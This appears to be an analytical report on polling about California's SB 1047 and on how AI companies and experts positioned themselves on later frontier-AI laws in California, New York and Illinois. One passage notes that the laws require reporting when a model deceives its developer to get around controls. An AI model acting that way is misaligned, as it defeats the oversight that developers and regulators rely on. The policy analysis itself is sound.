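State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as versions of them that cost over $10 million to modify. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, assess its risks before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and, as The Nation (2024) reported, be able to shut the model down in an emergency. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney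 general sue a developer that had ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry best practice, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. An early version would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, but an amendment of 15 August removed it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The polls side by side

Both supporters and opponents of the bill paid for polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the earliest, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release and "add reasonable safeguards" if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Another co-sponsor paid for a September poll, reported in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered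 Voter Omnibus* (2024), in which YouGov put almost the same description to voters across the country.

The AI Policy Institute ran four polls. The July question, in the institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' complaints about fearmongering and "needless" red tape that would drive companies out of the state. The institute's *Poll* reports the early August results. For the September poll, the institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

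The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association that opposed the bill, commissioned the other August poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some say companies might leave and take jobs with them.

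| Who paid | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters in California | None against | 77% | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides, supporters first | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
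| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters in California | Press release gives no question text | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters in California | None in favour | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters in the US | None against | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters in California | Both sides, opponents first | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

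The American Prospect also reports a late August poll by the AI Policy Institute that found 70% support for SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) mentions a separate poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.

The wording seems to have mattered more than who answered. David Binder Research polled Californians by phone and online, and YouGov polled an online panel of voters nationwide. They asked almost the same question four months apart and got 77% and 78%. The Chamber and the AI Policy Institute both surveyed about 1,000 Californians online in early August, but their results for support were 37 points apart.

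Among people who took a side, support for the bill was 71% and 75% in the two polls known to have given both sides' arguments. It was at least 12 points higher when the question left out the opponents' arguments, and at least 33 points lower when it left out the supporters' arguments. These gaps only roughly measure the arguments' effect, because the questions also described the bill differently.

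### What was wrong with the Chamber's question

The Chamber's poll never told respondents that the bill was about safety tests or preventing catastrophes. Just before the question on the bill, they read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The reference to small startups was also misleading, since few could spend $100 million training one model. According to The American Prospect, that was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied that the question took its language from the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face.

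Part of the Chamber's description had a better basis, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division when the poll took place. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, that agency had the lowest support (53%) of the eight parts of the bill that respondents rated separately. The Chamber's question therefore focused on the least popular of these parts and left out the more popular ones. Even with that wording, opposition fell short of a majority.

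The other side's polls were selective too. A description that mentions power grids and biological weapons but not compliance costs makes the bill hard to oppose. People could have formed very different ideas of the bill depending on which question they read. The public debate had the same problem. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and that some of the disagreement came from potential misrepresentations of its text.

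In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, individual parts of SB 1047 had more support than the whole bill. When respondents judged parts of the bill one at a time, with no arguments against them, 74% supported requiring safety measures and 73% supported an emergency shutdown. Only 59% had supported the bill after reading arguments from both sides. The opposing arguments or the less popular parts of the bill could explain the gap. The gap was similar in early August, when 80% to 83% supported each of four provisions and 65% supported the bill.

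### With and without a "not sure" answer

Two polls reported that 80% and 52% of people wanted the governor to sign the bill, mostly because they offered different answers. In YouGov's September poll, respondents could choose only "sign it" or "reject it", and 80% chose "sign it". In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure, 52 / (52 + 14) ≈ 79% wanted him to sign, almost the same as in YouGov's poll.

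The 80% figure isn't necessarily better. YouGov had just asked the same respondents whether they supported the bill, with "not sure" as an option, and 78% supported it, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. When they were then asked about signing the bill, without a "not sure" option, 80% chose to sign and 20% to reject. If nobody with an opinion changed it between the two questions, only a fifth of the unsure respondents chose signing. At that rate, the unsure respondents in the July poll would have raised the share for signing from 52% to only about 59%. Perhaps people who know little about a bill prefer to leave things as they are.

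Support can also appear to change when the share of unsure respondents changes. Between July and early August, support in the AI Policy Institute's polls rose from 59% to 65%. But opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, and among people who took a side, support fell slightly from 75% to 72%. The 6-point rise in support could also be due to chance, since the polls' margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points combine to about 7 points for the difference.

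Many people in the July poll who were unsure about SB 1047 still gave an opinion of it when "not sure" wasn't an option. Asked how their state representatives should vote on the bill, 38% said they weren't sure. Three questions later, the poll asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. The three answers add up to 99%, so nearly everyone whose answer was counted gave a view, including many who hadn't known how their representatives should vote. "Just right" received 60%, but it is a natural choice for someone who has no opinion and wants to move on, so this figure is weak evidence that Californians considered the bill well judged.

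The same caution applies to the 89% support for third-party review in Verasight's 2026 poll.

### Opinions formed while answering

Political scientists have long doubted that every poll answer reflects an opinion the person already had. Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people switched sides and back again that he concluded most had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. In the early 1990s, John Zaller proposed the milder explanation that people have partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, and their answer depends on which come to mind when they are asked.

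Zaller's explanation fits the SB 1047 polls well. Someone can worry about biological weapons and also dislike bureaucracy. The Chamber's question reminds them of the bureaucracy and YouGov's reminds them of the weapons, so the same person could sincerely oppose the bill in one poll and support it in the other. If people were answering at random, the results would not shift so strongly toward the arguments in the question.

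Even people who have never heard of SB 1047 can have long-held opinions that bear on it. In the survey by David Binder Research, 66% of Californians distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, and 25% trusted them. That distrust is a good reason to support outside checks when a pollster describes them.

Support for regulating AI doesn't seem to come mainly from people who know nothing about the subject, though the evidence is limited. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that tech workers in the July poll supported the bill by 64% to 17%. However, people who follow AI closely may also differ from others in other ways, and tech workers may not have read the bill.

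### How far does the version written with a critic settle the dispute?

After critics complained about the AI Policy Institute's earlier polls, its director, Daniel Colson, developed the September questions with Ball. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together.

AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* quotes the main question, which described the bill in fairly dry terms, listing safety protocols, audits, certified compliance, a new state board and civil actions by the attorney general. The question then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, and supporters' warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 62% and opposition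 25%, and 53% of Republicans were in favour.

Ball's involvement matters because a campaign group can make a question look balanced while giving its opponents a weak argument. Experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman suggest that hearing both sides reduces the influence of each, but that a strong argument still beats a weak one. The July question gave opponents the claim that supporters were fearmongering, which may have put some people off. Ball had every reason to choose a stronger argument, and support hardly changed.

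The order of the arguments doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Support was only 3 points higher and opposition 5 points higher in September, when the supporters came last, than in July, when they came first. If people simply sided with whoever spoke last, the bill should have done far better in September. This is not a clean test, because the arguments and the description of the bill also changed.

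The later questions in the same poll were less favourable to the bill:

| What respondents judged | For the bill | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill, after one argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Which side's arguments they agreed with, after hearing more of them | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Which side they agreed with, after hearing who supported and opposed it | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

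The second question added the argument that AI laws should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. The third named prominent people and groups on each side and added the argument that vague and extensive rules would burden startups. The share of Democrats in favour fell from 68% on the first question to 61% on the second and 50% on the third, while the share of Republicans went from 53% to 46% and then 47%. The named opponents included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi, a former House speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Democrats may have been following their own politicians, but the poll can't separate the effect of the names from that of the new arguments. Agreeing with one side is also not quite the same as supporting a bill.

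The collaboration therefore rebuts the charge that a campaign group's wording produced the majority. It does not show how opinion would hold up in a long public fight, with advertising and party leaders on both sides. Ball was also only one critic, and the Chamber of Commerce might have insisted on mentioning jobs and investment in the first question. Ball's argument about open-source AI may have meant little to people who had never heard the term.

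Giving respondents equal numbers of arguments for and against a bill also doesn't tell them which arguments are right. On open-source AI, Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes Wiener's reply that the bill took account of developers' concerns. For example, it had a $10 million threshold for modified models and limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Respondents heard the objection but not the reply, and a question that takes less than a minute to read has no room for both.

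The two sides' polls also produced results on who should regulate AI that look contradictory but are compatible. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal level was best for AI policy and 25% preferred the states. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law in the meantime. When the AI Policy Institute offered that position to voters nationwide in June 2026, half of them chose it.

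### Eight ways to ask about oversight

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in online panels, to find out how much wording affects answers about AI oversight in general. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the text of every question.

| Framing | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
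|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A focus on safety review or on opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
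| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Testing by government experts for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The questions differed in the policies they offered as well as in their wording, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. A person can reject "no regulation" and still prefer standards that companies write themselves, which probably explains the 16-point gap between the first row and the row on company-led standards.

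Wording is probably not the only reason support was 12 points higher for a testing bill (71%) than for testing by government experts (59%). Under the bill, companies would run the tests. The bill had 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans, but government testing had 56% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Democrats overwhelmingly disapproved of President Trump, and some may not have wanted his administration to examine AI models.

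The AI Policy Institute reports that several comparisons used split samples, in which random groups see different versions of a question. The published toplines don't mark any of the eight questions as going to only part of the sample, though they do mark follow-up questions about voting this way. If everyone answered all eight, people may have tried to be consistent, and the true effect of wording could be larger than the range suggests. Several questions also named bioweapons, which could have affected answers to later ones.

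The range also depends on which questions are included. The eight did not include a question about working with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Leaving it out was arguably reasonable, since it concerned international cooperation rather than federal oversight, but including it would have lowered the bottom of the range.

### The alternative can matter more than the proposal

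In the same poll, 57% chose to ban new data centres in their community when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails, 38% chose the ban. The ban was described the same way both times. The guardrails included safety requirements, transparency rules, and job protections such as retraining for workers, so the 19-point drop isn't due to AI safety rules alone.

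Wording has a larger effect on support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban in the first and not in the second. A campaigner could accurately quote either number, but neither measures how many people would support a ban if Congress were voting on one. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition, which is the most natural explanation.

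The 78% for mandatory safeguards was the highest of the eight figures partly because the alternative was so unattractive. That alternative imposed no new rules on developers and put all responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI models. The 65% support for required over voluntary review is better evidence of whether voters prefer strict rules to mild ones.

### How much of the agreement is a habit?

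The highest figures in the June poll came from agree-or-disagree statements. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements, may have raised these figures. Unlike the other questions, the statements also mentioned no drawbacks, and a guaranteed off switch sounds less demanding than a government review. The poll doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

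A pollster could measure the habit of agreeing with any statement by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "The most powerful AI systems do not need a guaranteed off switch". Suppose that 75% of people want an off switch, 15% don't, and 10% agree with anything. Then 85% will agree with the original statement and 25% with its opposite. The two figures add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points are the people who would agree with either statement. A second version takes little effort to write, but it has to be easy to understand, because some people misread negative statements.

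Acquiescence can't explain the whole majority. Forced-choice questions don't have an "agree" option, and more than 60% chose oversight in each of the five in the table. Respondents to the 2024 polls also distinguished between proposals, and their answers would probably have been more uniform if they were just in the habit of saying yes to safety. In July, support ranged from 53% for the Frontier Model Division to 74% for required safety measures. In early August, 51% said companies should not be able to redact information from the safety plans they had to publish, and 25% said they should.

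### Questions that state a cost

A law on frontier AI could delay new models, raise prices or help competitors in China. Most polls mention these drawbacks only as claims by opponents, which respondents may not believe. In the June 2026 poll, respondents were told that opponents of the testing bill said it "would slow innovation", and 71% supported the bill. This doesn't show that the 71% would accept slower innovation, because many of them may have thought the opponents were wrong.

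Quinnipiac and Gallup came closer by making slower development part of the choice, but neither poll specified how much slower it would be.

Competition with China seems to be a stronger objection in some contexts than in others. Shared international standards had the least support of the June proposals presented with arguments for and against, and respondents had read that adversaries such as China would continue "without restrictions". Yet 69% preferred a focus on safety review over helping American companies develop AI quickly, after reading that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors. Respondents to the question on international standards also read that foreign governments might influence US companies, so China may not have been the reason for the lower support.

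Few experiments seem to specify how much people would have to give up for AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment made respondents choose between safety and innovation, but the proposals stated only general aims, without amounts. Respondents who chose safety weren't told whether this meant waiting a month for a new model or ten years for a new medicine.

A more informative experiment would show people different costs at random. For example, one group could judge an audit requirement with no stated cost, a second could read that it would add $5 a month to the price of an AI service, and a third that it would add $15. If support were 70%, 60% and 45%, it would fall to half at roughly $12 a month, assuming a steady decline between $5 and $15. Researchers could do the same with delays. The answers would still be hypothetical, and people tend to be more generous in surveys than with their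 own money, but legislators would get an idea of how much support depends on the rules being cheap.

Majorities supported required safeguards in the AI Policy Institute's questions that gave both sides' arguments, including the one that a critic helped to write. The results from Gallup and Quinnipiac make it unlikely that one campaigning organisation's methods alone explain this. But the majority could be 59% or 78% in a single poll, depending on the question, so anyone who quotes an exact percentage should also quote the alternative that respondents rejected.

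## Did the experts and companies that endorsed the practices support laws requiring them?

AI companies and many of the specialists who study them have taken public positions on proposed laws, and legislators have made several practices from the 2023 survey legally required. We can therefore check whether the most popular practices became law, and whether their supporters still wanted them once a bill specified who would enforce them and what the penalty would be.

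### Which practices became legal duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its requirements are brief, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets them out in detail. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act.

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its main duties start in 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

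The table compares eight practices with the duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU rules. The scores are the 2023 averages on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Practice | 2023 score | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
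| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | Yes | Through own framework | Through own framework | Through own framework |
| Third-party model audit before deployment | 1.80 | Code only, with exceptions | No | No | No, but a yearly compliance audit |
| Report incidents | 1.72 | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect against espionage | 1.63 | Yes | Through own framework | Through own framework | Through own framework |
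| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | Code only, by the company's own criteria | No | No | No |
| Publish results of risk assessments | 1.43 | Code only, summaries where needed | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries |
| Treat internal use like outside release | 0.97 | Code only, partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 | Yes, for models above a size threshold | No | No, but the developer registers | No, but the developer registers |

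"Through own framework" means the company largely sets its own standard. The state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. They define this as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The document must cover topics such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the security of unreleased weights. The laws don't set the thresholds, so two companies could choose very different ones and both comply.

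Some legal duties are narrower than the statements specialists endorsed. The 2023 statement on incidents included near misses and reports to other labs. The state laws require reports only to the authorities, and most of the incidents they cover involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when, outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

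### Did the scores predict the laws?

The EU rules include all eight practices in some form, so they can't be used to test whether practices with higher scores were more likely to become law. The state laws allow a rough test because they cover five of the practices at least partly and omit three: model audits before deployment, pausing, and notifying the state of a launch. The five averaged 1.53, compared with 1.44 for the other three. The gap should have been much larger if agreement among specialists had determined what became law.

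The result changes when the respondents are split by where they worked, using the sector averages that Schuett and colleagues published.

| Group | Five practices in the state laws | Three practices left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Academics | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Civil society | 1.39 | 1.58 |

Lab staff preferred the practices that later became state law, while academics and people in civil society preferred the ones that were left out. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on eight hand-picked practices and on averages from at most 11 people in each of the two smaller groups. It does fit the content of the laws. Publishing a summary lets the company decide whether to release a model, whereas a pause takes that decision away, and advance notice gives a government the chance to interfere with it.

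Existing company practice also shaped the laws, much as Schuett and colleagues had hoped. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The legislators did not, however, wait for standards bodies to work out the details first.

A 2023 score can be out of date. Treating internal use like outside release was one of the less popular practices, yet all three states now require large developers to manage the risks of internal use and send the authorities summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. Pausing was far more popular, but none of the three laws includes it. A company that promised in its framework to pause would have to keep that promise, but it could remove the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

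### Third-party audits as a test case

Third-party model audits were among the most popular practices in 2023, but no US state required frontier developers to undergo any independent audit until Illinois did in 2026, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. Developers in those two states only have to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved with a new model.

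Illinois' audit also differs from the pre-release model audit that specialists endorsed with a score of 1.80. Under SB 315, an auditor checks once a year whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, and a model could be on the market for months before the audit begins. The Illinois audit is closer to another item in the 2023 survey, third-party audits of a lab's governance, which scored 1.34.

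The compliance audit could still be valuable. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can check whether a company kept the commitments in its framework, such as outside testing for every major model, but a company that committed to little can pass the audit while doing little.

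The four best-known state bills all included an annual audit requirement at some stage. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with one in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025, California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, New York dropped a similar requirement from RAISE after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Only the Illinois bill became law with its audit requirement. Broad agreement among specialists may have helped keep audits under consideration, but it was a poor predictor of whether a particular bill's final version would require them.

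### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

On 16 May 2023, eight days after the specialist survey closed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured independent audits and an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI therefore had a public position on regulation, separate from any views its employees may have given in an anonymous survey.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an early California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits. In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Meta was particularly concerned that developers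 would become liable for what others did with openly released models.

In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It proposed, among other changes, dropping the planned state agency and concentrating enforcement on companies whose models had caused a catastrophe, rather than on precautions beforehand. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigned for the bill, called this an attempt to "water it down". Legislators accepted several of the proposals in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. He did not formally endorse the bill.

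In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI went further than the companies had, signing a letter that urged Newsom to approve the bill. They wrote that it was feasible for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Signing was a bigger commitment than answering "strongly agree" in a survey, especially for people whose employers opposed the bill. But the signatories were a small fraction of the companies' thousands of employees, and some had already left, so the letter doesn't show what most lab employees thought.

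Academics publicly disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell called it "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that its liability rules and shutdown requirement would harm open-source developers and university research. A group of faculty and students at the University of California also wrote against the bill.

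Russell is one of the 33 named respondents to the 2023 survey, so at least one of them later supported a specific law. Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, are not among those named. Any of them could be among the 18 anonymous respondents, but their opposition is not evidence that specialists abandoned practices they had endorsed.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should adopt safety protocols, but he objected to how the bill decided what to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions,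 and for applying strict standards even to basic functions.

Someone who favoured every practice on the 2023 list could have shared these objections to the bill's design. But the objections don't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since it also covers only models above 10^26 operations, regardless of where people use them. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it still leaves out the smaller models he had mentioned.

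The two bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. SB 53 also followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto, so he may have found the case for it better supported. Even so, the burden on developers seems to have mattered at least as much as which models the bills covered.

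### How positions changed on later bills

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes | Supported after signing | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Supported after signing | Endorsed |
| Industry associations | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following the EU code or making an agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Industry associations such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

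New York's RAISE Act became weaker before the large companies welcomed it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how text similar to California's law replaced much of the original. The amended act has no such ban and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it and repeated that they wanted federal legislation.

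In Illinois, the two companies first backed opposing approaches. OpenAI supported a separate bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters, including those with 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic opposed it. The official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) limits the protection to developers that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI was thus willing to have the law make publishing safety plans a condition of legal protection.

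OpenAI later joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which requires audits. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, as saying the bill would help set a baseline for every leading developer. A shared baseline is a commercial reason to support regulation as well as a safety reason, because a company that already pays for outside evaluations is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors must pay for something similar.

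Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment on the bill, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. The Chamber of Progress, which lists Google among its corporate partners, wrote to oppose the bill. This isn't good evidence of Google's own position, since partners don't necessarily agree with all of the group's positions. But associations let companies benefit from opposition to a bill without publicly opposing it themselves.

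### Did companies do what they had promised?

In July 2023, two months after the specialist survey, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting unreleased model weights.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. In the specialist survey, 37 of the 38 people who answered had agreed that labs should protect themselves against espionage.

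The security score probably understates what companies were doing, because the study counted only public evidence and companies may have good reasons to keep their defences secret. But it does show that two years later, outsiders could not confirm that most companies had kept this promise, and the commitments had not named anyone to check.

Anthropic's policy on pausing is a clearer case, because the company changed its written promise. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. In February 2026, a new version removed this pledge, though Anthropic could still decide to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

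This is the collective action problem that participants in the 2023 workshop had described. The survey's statement on pausing did not mention competitors, so a respondent could have agreed with both the statement and Anthropic's new policy, reasoning that if one company stopped alone, a less careful one would take the lead. The change is therefore strong evidence that competition can lead a company to go back on a promise, but weaker evidence that anyone's view of pausing had changed.

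In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This is compatible with its opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier, when it also argued for federal regulation. Support for a specific federal bill would be more informative, since "national rules" could mean a strict licensing system or a weak law that replaces stricter state ones. SB 315 addresses this uncertainty by letting developers comply through federal rules instead only if those rules are substantially equivalent or stricter and include independent audits.

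Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Google and Meta thus agreed to outside auditing, which neither is known to have endorsed as a legal requirement in Illinois. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

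### Which explanation fits the record?

One explanation for the gap between surveys and bills is that employees answered for themselves. Schuett and colleagues state that respondents did not represent their organisations, so the answers of 25 lab staff shouldn't be treated as their companies' policy. In the 2024 employee letter, people at OpenAI, Google and Meta openly disagreed with their employers. But this can't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because Altman had endorsed licensing and audits as head of the company.

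Critics may also accept a practice but dislike the design of the bill requiring it. Anthropic, for example, asked for specific changes to SB 1047 and became more favourable when legislators made several of them. This explanation is harder to apply to the industry associations. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), the association NetChoice professed support for thoughtful AI governance but called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and its timeline unrealistic. NetChoice (2026) also complained about vague terms such as "meaningful human oversight". The final act uses that phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk without defining it further, but California's and New York's laws use the same wording.

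Illinois legislators amended the bill in response to some objections. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that one critic had said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and how to protect confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in frontier model safety. TechNet, another industry association, still objected that there were no national standards for such audits. The objection is fair, because the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without defining them for frontier models. But opposition that continues after several amendments is less likely to be only about details.

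The missing penalties and enforcers in the survey explain more. Companies became more supportive as bills moved away from liability and bans towards disclosure. The penalties also became small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum for a first violation there is $1 million, which is at most

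1 / 500 = 0.2%

of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or at least $15 million for the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nevertheless signed the EU code, while Meta refused. Signing is not a sign of enthusiasm for large fines, however, because the Act applies to companies whether they sign or not.

A more cynical explanation is that endorsing the practices never committed anyone to much. The uneven record on the White House commitments supports this, as does Google's and Meta's willingness to sign an unenforceable accord. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a law that imposes a real duty on them, to pay outsiders to inspect their internal controls and publish the results. They may have found this relatively easy to endorse because they already had safety frameworks and would gain from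 rules that bind their rivals.

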